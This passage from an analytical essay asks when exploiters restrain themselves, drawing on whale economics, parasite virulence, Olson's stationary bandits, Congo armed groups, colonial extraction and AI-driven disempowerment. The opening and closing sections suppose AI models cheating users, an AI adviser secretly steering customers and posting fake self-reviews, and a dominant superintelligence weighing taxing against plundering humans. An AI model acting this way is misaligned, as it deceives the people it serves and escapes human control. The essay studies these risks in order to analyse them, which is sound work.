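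If all copies of a model share one record, having many copies makes cheating riskier. The copies have much the same dispositions, so a report about one is evidence about all of them. Suppose each act of cheating has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered. A person who cheats 100 times has about a 1 per cent chance of exposure. If a model's copies cheat 100,000 times between them, exposure is almost certain, and users could then abandon every copy at once.

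This works only if people know which model they are dealing with. Companies can sell the same model under different names, or put a new version behind an old name. How cooperative a model is can change a lot between versions, so one version's good record may be weak evidence of how the next will behave.

A company usually lasts longer than any of its models and has more to lose. But lost sales hurt the company, and the model may not care about sales. The company's reputation restrains the model only if the company responds by retraining or withdrawing it, the model expects this, and the response would leave the model worse off by its own aims. Blaming the company for everything it sells also hurts its honest products along with the dishonest one, as the pea's treatment of mixed nodules does to honest partners. That may be a good thing if it gives the company a reason to check all its products.

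Shared records could make AI systems easier to hold to account than people, since software can log every dealing. Each user normally sees only their own dealings, so an AI adviser that steers one customer in fifty towards a worse product will look honest to nearly everyone, and only pooled records would reveal the pattern. Whoever keeps those records must also guard against forgery, because a system that can open many accounts can use them to post favourable reports about itself.

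A useful record must also distinguish exploitation from a refusal to be exploited. Jung and colleagues used a public score that rose by one point for each cooperative choice and fell by one for each defection, whoever the partner was. Under such a rule, a player who stops cooperating with an extortioner damages its own reputation, which gives victims a reason to keep giving in.

### When there is nowhere else to go

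If four companies supply nearly all the AI systems a hospital could use, and all four offer equally poor terms, the hospital gains nothing by switching. It would also have to move its records, retrain its staff and test the new system. Each company may gain as many dissatisfied customers from its rivals as it loses to them. The risk of losing customers restrains these companies only if at least one of them would profit by offering something better and hospitals could tell it was better.

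Leaving can also become harder over time. A patient exploiter might offer good terms at first and worsen them once the hospital can't manage without it. The hospital can protect itself by keeping a second supplier in use, even at some expense, so it can shift work between them as a soybean shifts resources between nodules. This is harder for an ordinary user, who has little work to shift and whose departure would barely affect the supplier.

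If one superintelligent AI system dominates, the people it exploits have no other system to switch to. A bad reputation would not deter it either, because people who had been warned would still have to deal with it.

People can now leave only by doing without the system, and how well they would manage depends on what they still control. People who kept their own farms, power stations and skills would have a better fallback than people who had handed them over. In the standard game, the most an extortioner can get rises from 4.33 to 4.93 a round if the partner's fallback drops from 1 to 0.1.

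Hobbes's reply to the Foole also would not apply to a dominant system that could defend and maintain itself without allies. Until it could, the system would have reason to protect its reputation.

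## Sparing the source: fisheries, parasites and rulers

An exploiter can ruin itself by taking too much, even if its victims have no strength or allies to resist with and nowhere else to go. A landlord whose tenants starve, for example, collects no more rent. This is the depletion argument, and it applies whenever the exploiter lives off something that its victims go on producing.

But the argument favours restraint only as far as restraint brings in more later, just as a dairy farmer feeds the cows well for the sake of the milk. Even where the argument succeeds, it supports moderate exploitation that can continue indefinitely, not an end to exploitation. Sometimes it doesn't support even that, as economists found when they asked what the owner of a whale population should do.

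### Whales as an investment

The usual explanation for overfishing is rivalry. If one crew spares a whale, another crew can kill it, so no crew gains by holding back. But in the mathematician Colin Clark's model, even a sole owner, who has no rivals, can earn the most by killing every animal (*Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, 1973). Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, credits this work with providing the framework for most later analysis of extinction.

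The model uses logistic growth, in which a population of N animals grows by rN(1 − N/K) a year, where r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room and K is the capacity, the largest population the habitat can support. Growth is slow when there are few animals to breed or when they crowd each other, and it is greatest at half of capacity.

Suppose the sea can support 100,000 whales, r is 5 per cent, each whale sells for $10,000, and catching one costs nothing. A population of 50,000 grows by 1,250 a year. The owner can catch that many every year forever, earning $12.5 million a year. Or the owner can catch some of the 50,000 now, invest the proceeds at interest rate i, and live on the interest plus a smaller yearly catch.

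| Whales kept | Yearly catch | Yearly income at i = 1% | At i = 3% | At i = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,250 | $12.5m | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| 40,000 | 1,200 | $13m | $15m | $17m |
| 20,000 | 800 | $11m | $17m | $23m |
| None | None | $5m | $15m | $25m |

The best plan follows from comparing two ways to use one more whale. Left in the sea, it adds r(1 − 2N/K) whales a year to the population's growth. Sold, it earns interest at rate i. The owner should keep catching until the two are equal, which happens at

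N = (K/2)(1 − i/r)

If the whales' maximum growth rate, r, is 5 per cent a year, the owner keeps the stock at 40 per cent of carrying capacity when the interest rate is 1 per cent, at 20 per cent when it is 3 per cent, and at zero when it is 5 per cent or more. At 5 per cent interest, the money from killing and selling 50,000 whales earns twice as much in the bank as the owner would earn by leaving them alive and harvesting their growth.

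This requires far more patience than the threat of retaliation does. An interest rate of i corresponds to a discount factor, δ, of 1/(1 + i), so a rate of 5 per cent gives a δ of about 0.95. In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, a δ of 0.5 is enough to make an agent hold back. The difference arises because whales breed so slowly. The same owner would spare a fish that multiplies at 50 per cent a year, keeping the stock at 45 per cent of capacity.

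Patience does not make the individual whale safer either. An owner who cares about the future as much as the present keeps the most whales, 50,000, and the species survives because the killing is sustainable. But that owner also kills the most whales each year, 1,250 compared with 800 for the owner facing 3 per cent interest.

Real whales have some protection that the simple model leaves out. As they become scarce, crews search longer for each one, until the search costs more than the catch is worth. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, Sinn (1982) examined a widely cited argument that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction can be optimal, and showed that the conclusion depended on special assumptions about how harvesting works. Under an assumption more common in fishery economics, even a species with very little capacity for growth should survive.

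Scarcity protects some species better than others. According to Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, a species survives if hunting stops being worthwhile before the population falls below the smallest size that can sustain itself. For example, a species that can recover from 500 animals survives if hunters give up at 1,000, but not if they still make a profit at 200.

The size of the starting stock can matter too. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that twice the catch is worth twice as much. They found that an interest rate above the species' growth potential then makes extinction the best plan only if the stock starts small. Cropper later showed, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, that if a species needs some minimum population to survive and its stock is small enough,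 a sole owner does best to finish it off whatever the discount rate. This is clearest when the population is already below the minimum and will die out anyway.

Rising prices give an owner a reason to spare whales, because a whale left alive can be sold for more later. If the price rises by 3 per cent a year, an owner facing 5 per cent interest behaves much like one facing 2 per cent, and keeps the whale population at 30 per cent of capacity.

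The cost of catching the last animals is probably the most important of these protections. It is a kind of strength on the victim's side, because being hard to find limits how many whales hunters take. The more easily an exploiter can take what it wants, the closer its situation is to Clark's bare model, in which only the growth rate and the interest rate matter.

### Why some parasites kill

Natural selection favours the parasite strain that infects the most new hosts, whether or not the old ones survive. The depletion argument, that a parasite which kills its host destroys its own home, is therefore only partly right. People once commonly assumed from it that parasites evolve to become harmless.

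A parasite that multiplies quickly usually produces more copies to pass on each day, but it also tends to kill its host sooner. Biologists call the harm it does virulence, and the conflict between spreading fast and spreading for long is the virulence trade-off. Roy Anderson and Robert May put it into a formula around 1980. The number of new hosts that each infected host infects, when nearly everyone is susceptible, is

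β/(α + μ + γ)

where β is the rate of new infections, α the death rate that the parasite causes, μ the death rate from everything else and γ the rate of recovery. If β didn't depend on α, the harmless strain would always win. If β rises with α, but by less and less, some intermediate level of harm does best.

Invented numbers for three strains illustrate the trade-off. The last column adds eight infections for every dead host, to cover the case where the parasite can also spread from carcasses.

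| Strain | New infections a day | Days infectious | Hosts killed | Total new infections | Total with spread from carcasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 20 | None | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 15 | Half | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 5 | All | 2 | 10 |

When only live hosts spread the disease, the moderate strain wins, although it kills half of the animals it infects.

The best-known real case is myxoma virus, which the Australian authorities released in 1950 to reduce wild rabbit numbers. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, usually in under two weeks. Mosquitoes carried the virus from the skin of sick rabbits to healthy ones, so a rabbit that died quickly left little time for the virus to spread. Within a few years, strains that took longer to kill had largely replaced the original. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues graded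 virus samples by testing them on laboratory rabbits, and the most common grade killed 70 to 95 per cent, typically after two and a half to four weeks. Even milder strains existed but never took over. Rabbits recovered from them sooner and had less virus in their skin for mosquitoes to pick up.

The virus went from killing nearly all of its hosts to killing most of them. This decline in deadliness didn't last, because resistant rabbits survived and bred. At one site, the proportion of wild rabbits that died from a standard test strain fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent over seven epidemics. A resistant rabbit quickly clears a moderate strain, as an ordinary rabbit clears a mild one, so selection began to favour harsher strains again. Some viruses collected in the 1990s were about as lethal to ordinary laboratory rabbits as the original had been, and they killed in a new way,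 by making the immune system collapse.

The myxoma case therefore gives weak support to the idea that exploiters become less harmful over time. The level of harm that best helped the virus spread depended on how resistant the rabbits were, and as the rabbits became more resistant, the virus became more virulent.

Extreme harm benefits a parasite that doesn't need a living host to spread. Anthrax normally spreads by killing its host. The bacteria form spores when the dead animal's blood is exposed to air, and the spores can survive in soil for decades until another animal grazes there. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which escaped into Australia's wild rabbits in 1995, kills within a few days, and flies carry it away from the carcasses. The virus shows no sign of having become milder, and field strains appear to have grown more lethal.

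Rivalry has the same effect on parasites as on whaling crews. If two strains share a host, the slower one gains nothing from its restraint, because the faster one kills the host anyway. A strain that has the host to itself can benefit from restraint, as Clark's sole owner can.

Some of the harm parasites do brings them no benefit. The bacteria that cause meningitis normally live in the throat and spread through coughs and close contact. When they invade the blood and the lining of the brain, they may kill the host, which ends their chances of spreading. This is self-defeating, but it persists because selection within a host favors bacteria that can multiply in the brain for a while, even if they never spread to another host.

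### Roving and stationary bandits

Human rulers can see further ahead than bacteria. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, and one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily while his army hunted down bandits, including White Wolf's large roving band. Most people there apparently preferred Feng, although he robbed them continuously and White Wolf would have moved on. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory on this puzzle in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

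A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, who holds one territory and keeps other thieves out, can take a regular share. His subjects keep the rest, which gives them a reason to work and save, so he collects more in the long run. In Olson's account, most governments of large societies began this way rather than by agreement among the governed.

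Suppose a ruler's subjects produce 100 a year untaxed and 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t, because higher taxes make work less worthwhile. His revenue is 100t(1 − t), which is 16 at a rate of 20 per cent, 25 at 50 per cent and 16 again at 80 per cent. If he wants the most revenue, he will hold the rate down to 50 per cent but no lower. His subjects then produce 50 and keep 25.

Once the subjects have produced their 50, the ruler could break his word and seize all of it. If they then never produce anything again, seizing yields 50 in total, while taxing them 25 a year forever yields 25/(1 − δ), so seizing is worse when δ exceeds 0.5. If he could still extract 10 a year from the ruined territory, seizing would be worse only when δ exceeds 0.625. Thompson makes the same comparison for a superintelligence that can either tax humans or plunder them.

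The ruler's revenue also gives him a reason to spend. Martin McGuire and Olson worked this out in a joint model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. The ruler chooses a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on public goods, such as courts, roads and defence, so as to maximise

t × Y(G, t) − G

where Y is the country's output. He raises the tax rate until the gain from a larger share exactly offsets the loss from a smaller output. He spends on public goods until the last dollar adds 1/t dollars to output, since he collects only a share t of what it adds.

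Olson calls this stake in the country's output an encompassing interest. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, a canal that costs $1 million and adds $3 million to output earns the ruler $1.5 million, so he builds it. A canal that costs the same but adds $1.5 million would still benefit the country, but it would earn him only $750,000, so he doesn't build it. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

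A ruling group has reason to tax less when it has a larger stake in the economy. Suppose the group collects all the taxes and also earns, through its own work, a third of the income left after tax. With the output function above, its best tax rate is 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a ruler who earns only taxes, because taxation also shrinks the group's own earnings. If the group earns half or more of the after-tax income, its best rate is zero. McGuire and Olson call this a "super-encompassing" interest. It is the only case in which the depletion argument rules out exploitation entirely, and it requires the exploiter to make much of its living in the same way as the exploited.

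Azfar and McGuire add that the exploited can do little to help themselves by levying their own taxes. Suppose an autocrat who taxes output at 50 per cent lets a province elect a local government, which may levy extra taxes to spend on public goods. The autocrat already spends up to the point where another dollar adds $2 to output, and the province keeps only $1 of that. The province would therefore just break even on any further spending, and it would lose overall because the extra tax would discourage work. A local government that cares about its voters therefore levies no extra tax. It would like to lower the autocrat's tax rate, but only the autocrat can do that.

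All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay. If he has a 50 per cent chance of losing power each year and would otherwise have a δ of 0.9, his effective δ is 0.45, and he does better to seize everything. Olson points out that a ruler who thinks only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money. In the extreme case he becomes a roving bandit again. Olson thinks this helps to explain why subjects wished their kings long lives, and why so many countries accepted hereditary succession even though a king's son was rarely the ablest candidate.

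Absolute power also works against its holder, even if he is patient. He would like to promise never to confiscate anything, because people who believed him would invest more and he could tax the results. But no court can hold him to his promise, and his heir may be less patient, so people invest less than they would under a ruler whom someone could restrain. Olson also observes, however, that determined autocrats have survived while imposing terrible suffering.

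*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, which doesn't fit Stalin or Mao. Olson does allow for other ambitions, such as military power and prestige, but these usually need revenue too. His model can therefore explain a ruler who squeezes peasants to pay for an army, but not one who wants to get rid of a class of people even if it reduces his revenue.

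### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Records from the earliest states are too poor to test Olson's account, but the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo is close to a modern equivalent. The central government lost control of large areas there in the 1990s, and dozens of armed groups fought over them. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses surveys of residents' memories to reconstruct the yearly histories of 239 villages and 411 mining sites.

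Some of the groups looked much like small states. By 2017 one had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed more than 38,000 adults. It took a census, collected a monthly tax from each person, issued mining permits, punished theft, and charged businesses a 10 per cent tax, set to compete with the government's rate.

Sánchez de la Sierra used two jumps in mineral prices to study when armed groups settle in one place. In 2000, processors rushed to buy coltan, an ore used in the new PlayStation 2, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is too bulky for miners to hide. Armed groups responded by taking control of coltan mines, mostly those near an airstrip from which traders could fly the ore out. They taxed the sacks as they left and guarded the workers. Attacks also became more common as groups fought over the mines.

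Gold became more valuable after 2006, but a day's output is tiny and easy to hide. The groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent their money. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed households and markets, and set up administrations to collect the money. In both cases, the groups responded to a more valuable source by taxing where it was practical.

Whether the villagers benefited depended on who taxed them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a local or regional militia ruled the village and 0.32 higher when members of the Congolese army did, but no higher under armed groups with foreign ties. These comparisons are imperfect because groups may choose villages that are already becoming richer, although the results hold after accounting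 for mineral prices. If the results are right, a settled bandit with no other ties to his victims may take the whole benefit of the order he provides.

The price shocks show that groups settle where there is more to tax, but not that a long time horizon restrains them. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *On the Ends of the State*. They studied the FDLR, an armed group that grew out of the forces responsible for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda and had weak ties to the Congolese population. By 2008 it ruled nearly all of one chiefdom in South Kivu province. It taxed every village in the sample there, earned about $500 a year from each in poll tax alone, ran courts, and rarely attacked the people it taxed, although it was notorious for brutality elsewhere.

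In March 2009 some 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers moved in and stopped the FDLR from collecting regular taxes in most of these villages, but they did not destroy the group. It withdrew to a nearby forest and came back at night to rob the same villages, in raids that usually lasted less than an hour. A former fighter told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". The yearly chance that the group would pillage a given village had been 9 per cent, and it rose by 23 percentage points relative to villages elsewhere.

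Henn and colleagues checked other explanations. The FDLR didn't make more attempts to conquer territory in these villages, and raids that villagers understood as punishment rose only slightly. Pillaging did not increase in the villages that the FDLR held outside the chiefdom, so a general breakdown of discipline is an unlikely cause. The evidence comes from one armed group and a small cluster of remote villages, and it relies on memory. But it is unusually direct, because the same group treated the same people differently once it could no longer expect to tax them.

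In a later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn and colleagues report that the military operation led to plunder but negotiating with rebels did not. Negotiating did, however, damage the state's legitimacy and encourage new rebel groups to form.

### When the source is worth keeping

An exploiter has reason to spare a source, whether whales, rabbits or villages, only if the source renews itself. Whales left in the sea produce more whales, and a farmer left with seed can grow another harvest. A robber gains nothing by leaving money in the purse of a traveller he will never see again. When the source is a fixed stock, restraint delays what the exploiter takes but does not increase it.

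Sparing the source is also worthwhile only if it grows faster than the exploiter's other possible investments. An agent that becomes more capable may find better investments, and so have less reason to spare the source. An owner whose best alternative is a savings account at 1 per cent keeps 40,000 whales, while one who can earn 5 per cent elsewhere keeps none. The source must also earn more than any other use of the space it occupies. Clark's whales live in water that nobody wants for another purpose, but a herd on fertile land has to earn its owner more than wheat would.

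Finally, the exploiter must be unable to replace the source easily. In the taxation example, a bandit earns 25 a year by taxing one town, or 50 once by plundering it. Suppose ten such towns lie within reach, and each recovers fully ten years after a raid. By plundering a different town each year, he earns 50 a year indefinitely, twice what he would earn by settling in one. Taxing all ten would earn him 250 a year, but only if he were strong enough to hold them all. While slave ships kept arriving, some sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean similarly reckoned that it was cheaper to work captives to death and buy more than to keep them alive and let them raise children.

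## Coalitions against the strong and how long extraction has lasted

The Caribbean planters could replace the people they worked to death, so depletion alone did not stop them. Such exploiters might still eventually fail for two other reasons. Domination may provoke the weak to join forces until they outmatch the strong. Extraction, which means organising a society so that a few people can exploit the rest, may also leave that society too poor to defend itself. Both have happened, but strong states have often beaten or outlasted the coalitions against them, and some extractive systems have lasted for centuries.

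### How small bands hold down their leaders

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) tried to explain why many small societies have no boss, when African great apes and people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states all live in dominance hierarchies. He argued that members of egalitarian societies keep each other equal on purpose, and called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers dominate their leaders. He objected to the usual explanation, that their surroundings or way of life made them equal, because egalitarian societies exist in a wide variety of settings.

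The methods are mostly mild. According to *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022), a blog post on Boehm's account, a band teases anyone who boasts or fails to share. If teasing fails, its members act as if the offender doesn't exist, which almost always works. One hunter-gatherer explained that his people call a boastful hunter's meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

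As with Hobbes's Foole, shunning works only on someone who needs the others, such as a hunter who depends on their food when his own hunt fails. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011) quotes Boehm as expecting equality where people live in "small, locally autonomous social and economic groups". Most people now live under states, so coalitions of this kind have not held everywhere. Boehm thought that a reverse dominance hierarchy contains a potentially explosive political tension, and that theories of how states formed should take it into account.

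### Why states let a conqueror rise

According to balance-of-power theory, states should likewise combine against any state that comes close to dominating them. Scholars developed the theory mainly from modern European history, where it seems to fit several wars. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked beyond modern Europe and found that balancing against a rising power often failed. Their companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), presents eight case studies from premodern and non-European systems.

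*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* reviews four books on the subject and concludes that the stronger versions of the theory "cannot survive" the evidence in them. A weaker version might survive. States may still worry about a rising power and try to resist it, but that doesn't mean they will succeed.

One obstacle is free riding, or benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Suppose a strong state takes 5 a year from each of ten weak ones. Its strength is 65 and each of theirs is 10, so any seven of them could defeat it. Each state that fights would lose 20. Freedom would be worth 50 to each weak state at a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, so each would fight if winning required all ten.

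But a weak state gains by joining only if exactly six others fight. If seven others fight, it can stay out and still go free. If fewer than six fight, joining loses it 20 and gains it nothing. All ten may therefore wait for someone else to start.

The strong state can also divide its victims. If it stops taking from four of them, the other six are too weak to win alone, and it still collects 30 a year. If its strength were only 35, it could exploit just three of the ten. The threat of a coalition therefore limits how many victims an agent can exploit at once, and the limit rises as the agent grows stronger. The states it spares might still fight if they expected to be exploited later.

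Weaker states may realise too late that they need to unite against a conqueror. Suppose a conqueror with a strength of 30 faces ten states with a strength of 10 each, and absorbs the strength of each state it defeats. After three conquests it has 60, and the seven remaining states have 70 between them. After the fourth it has 70 and they have 60. The others must unite before the fourth conquest, while most of them have lost nothing and can still hope that the conqueror will stop. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin defeated the others.

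Hunter-gatherer bands largely avoid these obstacles. Teasing a boaster involves almost no effort or risk, everyone in a band of thirty notices who doesn't join in, and the group acts when a man has done no more than brag about his hunting. States, by contrast, usually have to decide whether to go to war against an army that already exists.

### Peru's silver and Java's sugar

Much of the evidence that extraction makes societies poorer comes from former colonies. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the death rates of early European settlers to separate the effect of institutions on income from the effect of income on institutions. Where death rates were high, Europeans could not settle and were more likely to set up institutions for taking wealth out of the country, and these institutions persisted. In an earlier version of the paper,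 the economists attributed about three-quarters of the income differences between former colonies to institutions.

In a comment on the paper, the economist David Albouy (2012) objected that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates taken from other countries. The figures also mixed labourers, bishops and soldiers, and many of the soldiers were on campaign. Once Albouy allowed for these problems, the estimates became unreliable, often with infinite confidence intervals, so the data could not rule out even enormous effects in either direction. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that he had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, and that limiting the influence of extreme values strengthened their result. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, relays a colleague's report that many economists still distrust the data and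 the method.

From 1573 the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. This system, the mita, conscripted more than 17,000 men at a time. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of the mita's boundary in Peru rather than whole countries. It uses a stretch of the boundary where altitude, ethnic mix and taxes before 1573 were similar on both sides. Today households on the mita side consume about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common.

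Much of this harm seems to have come indirectly. The Spanish kept large estates out of the mita districts because landowners would have competed for the same workers. Elsewhere, landowners with secure property lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. When the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding in the former mita districts without giving the peasants enforceable titles. Others seized much of their land, and rebellions followed in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

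By then Spain had left. The mita had operated for nearly 240 years, and it ended in 1812 with the silver deposits depleted. The officials who designed it knew that earlier Spanish mining in the Caribbean had destroyed the local population, and they kept to an existing rule that no draft should take more than a seventh of a community's men. Concern about depleting the population therefore influenced the terms of the exploitation but did not end it.

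In Java, extraction seems to have left some places richer. From the early 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch colonial government forced peasants to grow sugar cane for 94 water-powered factories. At its peak, this system supplied more than a third of the Dutch government's income. Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared the real factory sites with 1,000 alternative layouts that would have suited the land equally well. People within a few kilometres of an old factory now consume about 10 per cent more than people over 10 kilometres away. Villages that had to grow cane have more schools than villages just outside the growing areas and are no poorer.

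Dell and Olken suggest two reasons for the contrast with Peru. Workers had to process the heavy cane near the fields, so the Dutch built factories in the countryside, and other food industries grew up around them. The Dutch also built roads and railways to carry the sugar to port. The mita, by contrast, forced men to work in distant mines and left little behind. The comparison covers places within colonial Java, so it doesn't show how Java would have fared without the Dutch. It also doesn't show that the peasants who grew the cane were better off, although their descendants inherited the roads.

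These studies all measure what happened to the exploited region, but whether exploitation defeated itself depends on what happened to the exploiter. Neither Peru's poverty nor Java's schools affected Spanish or Dutch revenue at the time. To call the mita self-defeating, we would need evidence that Spain could have earned more by treating the miners better. Spanish officials turned to forced labour because epidemics had killed many workers and driven up wages.

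### When a poorer society loses

Extraction might still harm an exploiter by leaving it weaker than a milder rival. In the earlier tax example for Olson's stationary bandit, a ruler who takes 50 per cent collects 25 a year, while one who takes 20 per cent collects 16. The harsher ruler can afford the larger army at first. If the milder ruler's economy grows one percentage point a year faster, his revenue catches up after about 45 years. If it grows two points faster, this takes about 23 years. A harsh ruler who is already fifty may die before then, and a ruler without rivals does not face this problem.

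Slavery in the American South was profitable, but it eventually ruined the slaveholders. Economic historians have generally found that slaveholders' returns compared well with other investments. The price of enslaved people was rising in the 1850s, so buyers evidently did not expect the system to collapse. It ended because the slaveholding states seceded and lost a war against a North with more people and far more industry. Slaveholders lost the entire value of the people they had claimed to own, though those who had sold up or died before the war kept their gains. It is harder to establish whether slavery had held back the South's industry and so helped to lose the war.

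Luke Kemp argues more broadly in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, that extractive societies become fragile. As elites take more, they fight over the proceeds, corruption spreads and ordinary people grow poorer, until a drought, epidemic or invasion brings down a society that might otherwise have survived it.

Nearly every past state has ended, and most large ones were extractive, so a long list of fallen extractive states doesn't show that extraction shortened their lives. Imagine 90 extractive states and 10 mild ones, each with a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century. On average, 18 extractive states and 2 mild ones would collapse. Nine-tenths of the fallen states would be extractive, even though extraction made no difference to their chances. To show that extraction did make a difference, we would have to compare how long both kinds of state lasted,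 and judge how extractive each was without knowing its fate. Historians who know that an empire fell can easily find greed and corruption in its last decades, but they may pay less attention to similar behaviour in an empire that survived.

Extraction may not be a mistake even if it is certain to collapse eventually. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, only about 5 per cent of the present value of a steady, perpetual income comes from the years after the first hundred. If the income ends after 240 years, as in Peru, the exploiter loses less than 0.1 per cent of that value. Slow decay should therefore worry only an extraordinarily patient exploiter. At an interest rate of 0.1 per cent, for example, nearly four-fifths of the value comes after the first 240 years.

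### What automation could change for rulers

Rulers have also depended on the people they exploit, and AI may reduce that dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests largely because they needed people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services, and the staff can refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow the government.

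| What has ended regimes | What automation could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Surveillance could find organisers early, and autonomous weapons could suppress crowds | Sabotage of power supplies, chip factories or networks |
| Soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Machines could do their jobs | Dependence on whoever controls the machines |
| Disputed succession | AI systems could go on carrying out a dead ruler's wishes | Rivals who control some of the systems |
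| Invasion | Little, because other states can automate too | The threat itself, unless one state dominates the rest |
| The need for willing labour | AI systems could do the work and generate the taxes | Jobs that machines cannot yet do |

Of these changes, replacing soldiers may matter most to a dictator. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they have relatives in it. An automated force would remove that doubt, but only if the ruler controlled it. Kulveit and colleagues attach the same condition when they list the advantages of AI officials, which would not take bribes or build their own power bases. The ruler would still have to keep out hackers and trust the engineers who maintain the systems, and would be worse off still if the systems pursued aims of their own.

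Rivalry between states would not necessarily protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. For example, a state that wanted motivated soldiers and skilled workers had reason to offer schools and political rights. If machines did most of the fighting and the work, the same competition would push states to spend on machines instead.

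### Oil states as a preview

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state that lives off AI to one that lives off oil, which political scientists call a rentier state. Because a rentier state's money comes from oil, its government earns little by educating its citizens or helping them start businesses. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in citizens even further. Oil runs out, and a country needs people to extract it and to run the government and army, whereas AI could keep improving and eventually do all of these jobs.

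Some oil states have treated their people much better than others, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had the same ruler throughout those years, who had taken power in the 1970s, when the country was poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face. An autocrat who fears a revolt has reason to buy support with hospitals and schools.

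Their explanation suggests that a ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still treat them well if they can overthrow him. AI could remove this reason for treating them well too. Drago and Laine expect autocrats with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat, and they note that a ruler who makes concessions under pressure can withdraw them once the pressure is gone.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. But it was already a stable democracy with a capable, largely honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could build such institutions quickly.

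In a LessWrong discussion of the essays, Simon Lermen questioned the resource-curse explanation and the comparison between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two countries differ in far more than their sources of government revenue, and Congo's long history of war could explain much of its poverty. Drago and Laine replied by citing research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is somewhat better because income and length of rule are similar, but it still involves only two countries. None of these states has tried to manage without human soldiers and officials, so evidence from oil states covers only part of what automation would change.

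### Whether people would resist in time

People would still have most of their leverage while rulers were automating. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI. He adds that people act on what they expect. For example, a rumour of bankruptcy can make a bank fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore cause major conflict before any system was capable of taking over.

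This is a fair criticism, and people who foresee losing their leverage have the same reason to act early as a declining state. But their opposition could fail. Resistance to automation would face free riding, since a company or country that held back alone would lose business or military strength to the others. Governments could divide their opponents by protecting a few professions or paying generous benefits to some voters. People might also recognise the problem late. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path on which incomes rise, crime falls and public services improve while citizens lose the ability to influence any of it. They also expect companies that profit from automation to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion.

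### Regimes that might never end

If automation removed enough of these threats, a regime might last far longer than any in history. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, uses "lock-in" for the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. He counts it among the weakest parts of his argument about the importance of this century, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The little support he could offer included some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

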